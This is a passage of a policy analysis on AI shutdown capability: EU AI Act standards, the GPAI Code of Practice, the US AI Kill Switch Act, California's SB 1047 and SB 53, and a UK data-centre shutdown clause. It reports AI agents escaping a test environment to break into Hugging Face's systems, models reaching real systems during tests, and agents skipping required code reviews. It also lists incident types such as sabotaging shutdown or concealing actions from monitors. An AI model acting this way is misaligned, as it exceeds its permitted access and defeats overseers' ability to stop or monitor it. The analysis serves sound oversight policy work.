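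If the legal duties start on a fixed date, a late standard doesn't delay them, and the company has to prove compliance without it. In the earlier example of a shutdown control, a harmonised standard saved the company $1.5 million in proving compliance. The company loses that saving if the standard is late, so it has a reason to help finish the standard on time.

This reasoning assumes that legislators will keep to the date, and they have already moved it once. Let *x* be the probability that late standards lead to another 12-month postponement, which would save the company $1.2 million. Delay is then worthwhile for the company if, in millions of dollars,

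1.2*x* > 1.5(1 − *x*),

which is true when *x* is above about 56%. The figures are invented, and few companies would be that confident of another postponement. But each one makes the next easier to expect. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission complained of problems within JTC 21 but did not accuse any company of delaying the work on purpose.

#### Systems already on the market

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

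The exemption applies to each type and model of system, not to each copy. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same design to thousands of employers without ever meeting the Act's logging and stopping requirements, while a competitor that launches on 3 December must meet them all.

Critics say this rewards companies for releasing risky systems early. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky calls the exemption a "loophole" and argues that companies with the riskiest systems have the strongest incentive to use it, because they have the most obligations to avoid. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warns that a hiring system released before the deadline might stay outside the law indefinitely.

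The exemption may not last long for AI agents, since providers update them often and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change. But a provider might also put off useful changes, such as redesigning a poor stop control, for fear of bringing the whole system under the Act.

#### Was the delay justified?

Supporters argue that companies need to know what the law requires before they have to obey it. Danish Standards says that standards make it easier to turn the Act's requirements into concrete processes. The law firm Cooley points out that under the original timetable, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. A provider that built its own version of a "safe state" in 2026 might have had to rebuild it when the standard appeared.

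This argument is strong for terms that the Act leaves undefined, but weaker for basic engineering. A provider doesn't need a harmonised standard to know that a stop button should end every process an agent has launched. Legislators could also have allowed more time without rewarding early release, by exempting only systems sold before the original date of 2 August 2026. Systems released after that date would have had until December 2027 to comply.

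The delay has not satisfied people who think the Act demands too much, either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that they only give Brussels more time. Companies will face much the same duties in December 2027, and whether they can interpret them by then depends largely on JTC 21.

### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

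JTC 21's standards will influence how companies protect people's safety and fundamental rights, but outsiders can't easily find out who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee. It wanted the Commission to publish the names of experts' employers and consultants' clients, along with the minutes of meetings. The Ombudsman sent the Commission detailed questions in September 2025.

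The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules. It said companies have to take part because they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. The Commission's own expert groups have conflict-of-interest rules, but applying the same rules in JTC 21 would exclude companies that sell AI systems.

It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is limited evidence of balance, because an independent expert might be a consultant with a large technology company as a client, and the public has no list of clients to check. The Commission had no official figures on whom the experts represent, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each of them. A headcount also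 doesn't show which experts have time to attend every meeting and write the text.

CEN and CENELEC say the committee has attracted the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation. The groups that represent small businesses, consumers, environmentalists and trade unions all follow its work. The small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions' representative chairs a task group on inclusiveness. EU funding helps, but it is modest. The consumer group receives about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and the trade union group receives €366,000.

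On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the names of experts' employers and clients would be an easy first step. Companies could still contribute, and readers could see whether the people arguing for a milder stop requirement worked for companies that would have to meet it.

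#### Paying to read the law

Like TS 8200, the draft on human oversight costs money to read. DIN sells it from €105.20.

In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards requested by two groups that campaign for free access to the law. It reasoned that such standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. According to the European Economic and Social Committee (2026), a Commission official later summarised the Court's position as being that standards should be "public, free, and accessible".

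The Commission interprets the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The public would therefore have a right of access to EN 18286 but not yet to the drafts on logging and oversight. This interpretation is legally plausible, but it gives people access only after the committee has made its main decisions. They can comment during the enquiry, but that is harder if they haven't read the draft.

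The Commission's proposed standardisation law would make standards developed under EU law available free through dedicated repositories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The standards bodies rely partly on sales. If governments don't replace the lost income, the bodies may have to charge participants more, which would make it harder for small organisations to take part.

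### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The harmonised standards in the table are for high-risk systems. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and these duties began to apply in August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It relies instead on a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

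Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must meet the legal duties behind it either way. They can use the Code to help show that they comply, though it gives no presumption of conformity.

The Code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Loss of control over a model is one of the risks that providers must assess. Three parts of the chapter bear on monitoring and shutdown:

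- Providers must keep monitoring a model's risks after release and give independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions.
- Providers must set criteria in advance for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If it is not, they must reduce it before proceeding, and where necessary hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

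The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must also assign four roles within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

These requirements prescribe processes but few measurable results. The Code sets no maximum time for withdrawing a model and does not require providers to test that withdrawal works. Providers propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they do under the Seoul commitments. Withdrawing a model does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

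Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements and show by other means that it does.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers and fines make the Code's provisions on withdrawal more credible than the Seoul commitments, which had no penalties. After four months, it is too early to know how readily the AI Office will use its powers.

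Regulation 2026/1744 also puts the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office would therefore supervise both OpenAI's models and its coding agent, which should make it less likely that a problem is missed because responsibility is split between two regulators. For these systems, the Office can carry out inspections and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover.

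But supervision doesn't make an agent high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and the stop requirement in Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. EU law therefore lets the Commission take the whole model underlying an ordinary coding agent off the market, but doesn't explicitly require a button that stops the agent.

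## American and British proposals to require shutdown capability

In 2026, legislators in Washington and London proposed laws that would require AI companies or data centres to be able to shut AI systems down. The main proposals would also let the government order a shutdown. People tend to call both the requirement and the government power a "kill switch", but a law could contain either without the other, and many objections apply only to the power.

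### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. The text on Lieu's website is a print dated 13 July. The Department of Homeland Security would write and enforce the rules through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

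On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

#### Which companies it covers

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It imposes duties on a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

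The revenue test is ambiguous. If it applies to each model separately, a model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so its developer would have no duties for it until 2027 at the earliest. By then a newer model might have replaced it. If the test applies to all of a company's large models together, the biggest developers would qualify at once. CISA could settle the question, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

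CISA must also consider how developers make their weights available. A developer that only publishes weights for download might not count as offering a hosted service, and it couldn't stop the downloaded copies anyway.

#### What a company must be able to do

A covered company would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

1. stop inference
2. end users' access to the system
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky
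4. shut the system down

The first three are fairly clear, but the bill doesn't define "shut down". It presumably means more than stopping inference, or the fourth item would add nothing. It can't mean deleting the weights in an emergency, because a company under an emergency order has to preserve them. It might mean ending every process an agent has launched, but those processes often run on a customer's computers. In the database migration described earlier, the retailer's own server could have kept deleting orders after the model's developer stopped inference.

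CISA must also consider requiring milder measures that match how severe and immediate a risk is, though the final rule could leave them out. These include slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The last is the closest the bill comes to a safe state, and it may be the most useful measure for a hospital or bank that relies on the model.

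The bill sets no time limit for a stop and doesn't require companies to test one. Officials could investigate and demand documents at any time, but they would have to inspect a company only after it reported that it had obeyed an emergency order. An emergency could therefore be the first full test of a company's shutdown control.

#### A rule due before the standards

CISA would have to issue the binding rule within 90 days of enactment and publish "voluntary standards for shutting down a covered technology" within 180 days of enactment. Companies could therefore face a legal duty for three months before CISA published advice on how to meet it.

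Ninety days is very little time for a detailed rule, since American agencies normally publish a proposal and consider public comments first. CISA might miss the deadline or only repeat the four capabilities from the bill. If it only repeated them, each company would have to decide what "shut down" means and risk the department disagreeing.

The EU had a similar problem and postponed its high-risk duties partly because the standards were late. The American bill partly addresses this, because CISA must reissue the rule every year and could add details from the standards to the second version. That could work well if officials enforced the first version leniently. It would be better to require the simplest capabilities, such as stopping inference, at once and the rest after the standards appear.

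CISA would publish the voluntary standards itself, with no required vote by a standards body, so they would be closer to NIST's guidance than to the standards of ISO/IEC or CEN and CENELEC. The bill gives companies no presumption of conformity or safe harbour for following them, so a company could meet every standard and still break the rule.

#### Penalties

A company that violates the law could be fined up to $2 million a day. In the earlier adoption model, a company saved $4 million by going without a proper shutdown control. If it went without one for 90 days, the maximum fine would be $180 million. At that fine, adopting the control would be cheaper if the chance of getting caught were above about 2.2%.

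But a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of its discovery. This is fair to a company that finds a fault in its own tests, but it also lets a company that never tests its stop control wait for somebody else to find a fault, then repair it without penalty. A company would have more reason to look for faults if the grace period applied only to those it found and reported itself.

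Under the bill, freedom-of-information laws would also not apply to the non-public information that companies submit. Some secrecy is sensible, because details of a shutdown control could help an attacker disable it. But customers would have no right to see whether one developer's control failed more often than another's.

#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

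- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

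Companies would have to report such incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them.

The last category has no minimum level of harm. One of its examples is a system that alters operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, which could include quite ordinary misbehaviour. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that AI agents at the company HelmGuard changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews. If an agent built on a covered model did that, its developer might have to report it to Homeland Security, and the Secretary would have legal grounds for an order. The order would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary couldn't properly shut down a whole model over a skipped code review, but CISA would still receive many trivial reports.

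The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no universal switch and no direct access to developers' servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check this, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

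A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. A company might therefore have to obey a mistaken order for a week while waiting for the Secretary's answer, unless a court intervened sooner.

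A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. This may not deter the largest developers, since a company that earns $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $27 million a day. However, the department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, and few companies would want to defy a judge.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face incident?

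Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had been testing internally how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. An agent that combined a GPT model with an unreleased one left the test environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) and Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*.

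The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to this incident. But it is doubtful that the bill would have applied, for three reasons.

First, one of the models was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. The text could also be read to cover unreleased systems, because it defines a covered system by the cost of its computing power and applies the test of outside availability to the company. OpenAI sells access to other large models, so it might count as a covered company with duties for all its large models, including unreleased ones. CISA or a court would have to decide which reading is correct.

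The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. An incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that everything happened during a structured test. The department could reply that the test ended when the agent left its environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's live systems were plainly not part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could still argue that the exclusion applies.

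Finally, the incident has to fit one of the four categories. Roll Call's account mentions no deaths, no damage near $100 million and no resistance to a shutdown. That leaves loss of control, which requires an unintended goal. OpenAI had prompted the models to pursue advanced exploitation, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". The department could answer that OpenAI never intended an attack on another company, and that the models broke a safety restriction by leaving the test environment. This seems the better argument, though it depends on how broadly a court reads "goal".

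The bill might therefore have applied, but only after a legal dispute. Even a clear definition would not have helped much during the break-in, because the power to issue orders begins only after an incident, and three parts of the government would have had to confer. OpenAI's problem was probably that it did not notice the break-in in time. An early alert, like the one in its later replay of the incident, would have given staff time to use even a simple off switch, but the bill does not require monitoring.

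Without the testing exclusion, a developer whose model resisted shutdown in a safety test would have to report a federal incident and could face an order, so developers might run fewer tests. Congress could keep this protection and close the gap by excluding only incidents whose effects stay inside the test environment.

The same gap could matter again. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* describes cases in which a configuration error let Anthropic's models reach real systems during testing, although the models had been told they were in a simulation.

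### California, Montana and the FRONTIER Act

California's legislature passed a broader shutdown duty two years earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a model that cost more than $100 million. The term covered training, the model, and any modified versions, so the duty would have applied to an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face incident. The bill sensibly limited this duty to what the developer still controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop customers' models.

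Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller models might be just as dangerous in some uses. The AI Kill Switch Act is open to the same objection, since it also starts from a $100 million threshold.

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they take account of national and international standards, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. It doesn't require a shutdown control.

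SB 53 handles testing more precisely than the federal bill. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count as a critical incident unless it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Deception during a test of hacking skill could therefore still count if the test wasn't meant to produce it. But the state law is narrower than the federal bill on loss of control, which counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face incident would probably not have qualified under that provision.

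Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires companies that use AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that considers NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. This makes the documents harder to ignore, but a company can consider a standard without adopting any of it. Neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 specifies how an AI system should stop.

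A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Shutdown capability isn't on that list, so a state might still be able to require it. But if the state couldn't also require audits or incident reports, it would have trouble finding out whether the shutdown control worked.

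On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version, which would preempt weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. Lieu also says he would reject a federal standard that stops states from setting stricter rules.

### Britain's proposal to stop AI at the data centre

The American bill places the shutdown duty on the company that offers the model, while a British proposal placed it on data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it as new clause 12, on "last-resort powers", of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates Britain's rules on protecting essential services from cyberattacks and extends them to data centres. Eleven other MPs and the campaign group ControlAI supported the clause.

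Under the clause, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), regulations could let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The Secretary would need reasonable grounds to believe that three conditions held:

- something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network
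- an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life

These conditions are stricter than the American bill's loss-of-control category, which could cover an agent that skips a code review. The British clause also requires more preparation. Data centres would need to have the technical means to carry out an order, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Without exercises, a company that "maintains a capability" might never learn that its night shift doesn't know which servers to stop.

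A shutdown control at the data centre also works when the developer can't or won't help. If criminals ran downloaded weights on rented computers in Britain, the developer would have no way to shut the model down, but the data centre could still cut the power.

The disadvantage is that other customers' systems could lose power too. Many data centres rent out space and electricity and can't easily tell which customer's servers run which AI system. An operator who had to act quickly might have to stop everything, including a hospital's appointment system in the same building. This would be like a category 0 stop for dozens of unrelated businesses. Those businesses might also wait a long time for service to return, because the clause would require a review and steps to prevent a recurrence before the data centre could resume.

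ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said the clause would also help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The clause's text gives this claim little support, because it covered only AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, not models still in a laboratory. The American bill may also exclude such models.

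#### What happened to the clause

The House of Commons debated new clause 12, the shutdown clause, with many other amendments on 16 June 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). MPs voted on only three amendments that day (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), and new clause 12 wasn't one of them.

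Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised version in the House of Lords, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It extended the duties to companies that deploy AI systems on a large scale, and set a maximum sentence of two years in prison for failing to meet them. It also covered emergencies caused by any AI system operating from a data centre, which would have included unreleased models.

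Kidron separately proposed that certain AI products should need approval from the AI Security Institute, a government body, before release in Britain. Providers would have to show that their products were incapable of evading shutdown. That is much harder than showing that a stop control works, because even 300 successful trials can't prove that failure is impossible.

The government rejected the shutdown amendment on the grounds that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. TechRadar reports that the government also said blocking models at home wouldn't prevent people from building or misusing them elsewhere. This is correct, and a good reason not to expect too much of the clause. A minister could close a data centre near London while the same model kept running in Virginia. But it doesn't answer the narrower argument that the clause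 would help when the computers causing the emergency are in Britain. Some in the industry said that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The British government chose to collect information instead. On 12 October it announced that it would look at how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents and learn from near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the amendment as broader, with wide discretion to inspect AI companies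 anywhere in the world and make them test their models.

MPs debated the bill again in late November. Miller writes that its AI clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked for an example of such an incident, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. Miller objects that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. His company monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules, but near-miss reports would help a regulator learn about faulty stop controls before an emergency.

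### The case against government shutdown powers

Thierer's first criticism of the American bill is that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use it immediately to solve a cyber intrusion. The earlier arithmetic on monitoring supports this criticism, since a fast agent could take tens of thousands of actions while officials consulted one another.

He also expects companies to do no more than the government requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". This concern is especially strong here because a bill that requires four capabilities and no tests sets a low minimum, and a developer could advertise its compliance to customers who assumed that somebody had checked. However, the objection supports a stricter standard at least as much as it supports having no law.

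Thierer's most serious concern is that a government able to switch off AI models, which now carry a great deal of speech and information, might do so for political reasons. Reason compares the bill to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because of fears for free speech. The AI bill has some protections against abuse, including the list of incidents, the proportionality rule, the report to Congress and the right to go to court. But the Secretary both decides whether an incident has occurred and hears the first appeal against that decision. Because loss of control counts as an incident even if it causes no harm, a Secretary looking for a pretext could probably find an agent somewhere that had pursued an unintended goal.

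Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who decides to shut down an AI system, what gets shut off and when a shutdown is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act clearly names the Secretary as the decision-maker. It is less clear about what gets shut off, because it doesn't define "shut down", and about when a shutdown is justified, because its incident categories may miss a break-in at another company while covering a skipped code review.

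#### The shutdown of June 2026

Critics and supporters of these proposals can both cite an order the Commerce Department issued on 12 June 2026. The department used export controls to require Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call. Anthropic said the government had learned of a method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the controls later that month.

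The order shows how a shutdown can harm people who had nothing to do with the danger. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out that the order cut off British users without warning. TechRadar's article, whose author works for a software company, argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so stopping all of them to contain one agent could do more damage than the agent. That is a strong argument against a single switch for everything, but a weaker one against the American bill's option of suspending one account or pattern of use.

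Supporters draw a different lesson, that the government already has a shutdown power of sorts but lacks suitable rules for using it. Alan Rozenshtein made this point in an article summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which argues that no coherent legal framework governs when officials should use such power. Lieu's office complains that the department had to use an export law "awkwardly". A dedicated law with fixed criteria and a quick appeal could be safer than improvisation.

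The bill would only partly deliver this. It wouldn't repeal the export controls, so officials could still use them when the bill's conditions were inconvenient. It also might not have applied in June, because a known way around a model's safeguards is a danger rather than one of the four kinds of incident.

#### The sponsors' other arguments

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, says, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers their competitors can't. If he is right, though, developers already have a commercial reason to build the controls, which weakens the case for requiring them.

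Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI makes a better argument for a mandate. He says no law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut one down when it causes serious harm. Companies that run models on their own computers can nearly always stop inference, so requiring them to be able to would change little. But they have less reason to prepare a fallback for services that depend on the model or to test the whole shutdown sequence. Requiring both would add more, though CISA could leave the fallback out of its rule.

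### A duty without the power

The laws and proposals combine the duty and the power differently.

| Law or proposal | Who must be able to stop a system | Who in government can order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers and large computing clusters | A court, at the state's request | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Nobody | Nobody | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US | Large developers | The Secretary of Homeland Security | In committee |
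| New clause 12, UK | Data centres | The Secretary of State | No vote in the Commons |
| Lords version of the clause | Data centres and large AI providers | The Secretary of State | Rejected by the government |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The Commission, for general-purpose models | Partly in force |

The objections about political abuse, slow decisions and unclear authority mostly concern the government's power to order a stop. They aren't reasons for Congress to reject a duty under which each company decides when to stop its own system. The worry about a false baseline and the lack of a definition of "shut down" do apply to that duty.

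An attacker could seize a control that a company builds for its own use, or a government could later order the company to use it. Requiring the control therefore makes a future shutdown power easier to exercise. But a shutdown power without the matching capability can be worse. In June, Anthropic had no means of carrying out the narrow order it received, so it had to cut off everyone.

Congress could require companies to maintain a stop control without also authorizing orders to use it, but some companies would have a financial reason not to use the control. The developer in the earlier example expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm. An order to use the control would change that developer's decision, but a duty to maintain it would not.

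A legislature worried about abuse could let officials order a short suspension, perhaps of 72 hours, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. It could also compensate companies for mistaken orders. The British clause would have let the High Court award such compensation in some cases. These rules would give officials a reason to choose the narrowest measure that worked, and would let a company obey an order immediately and dispute the cost later.
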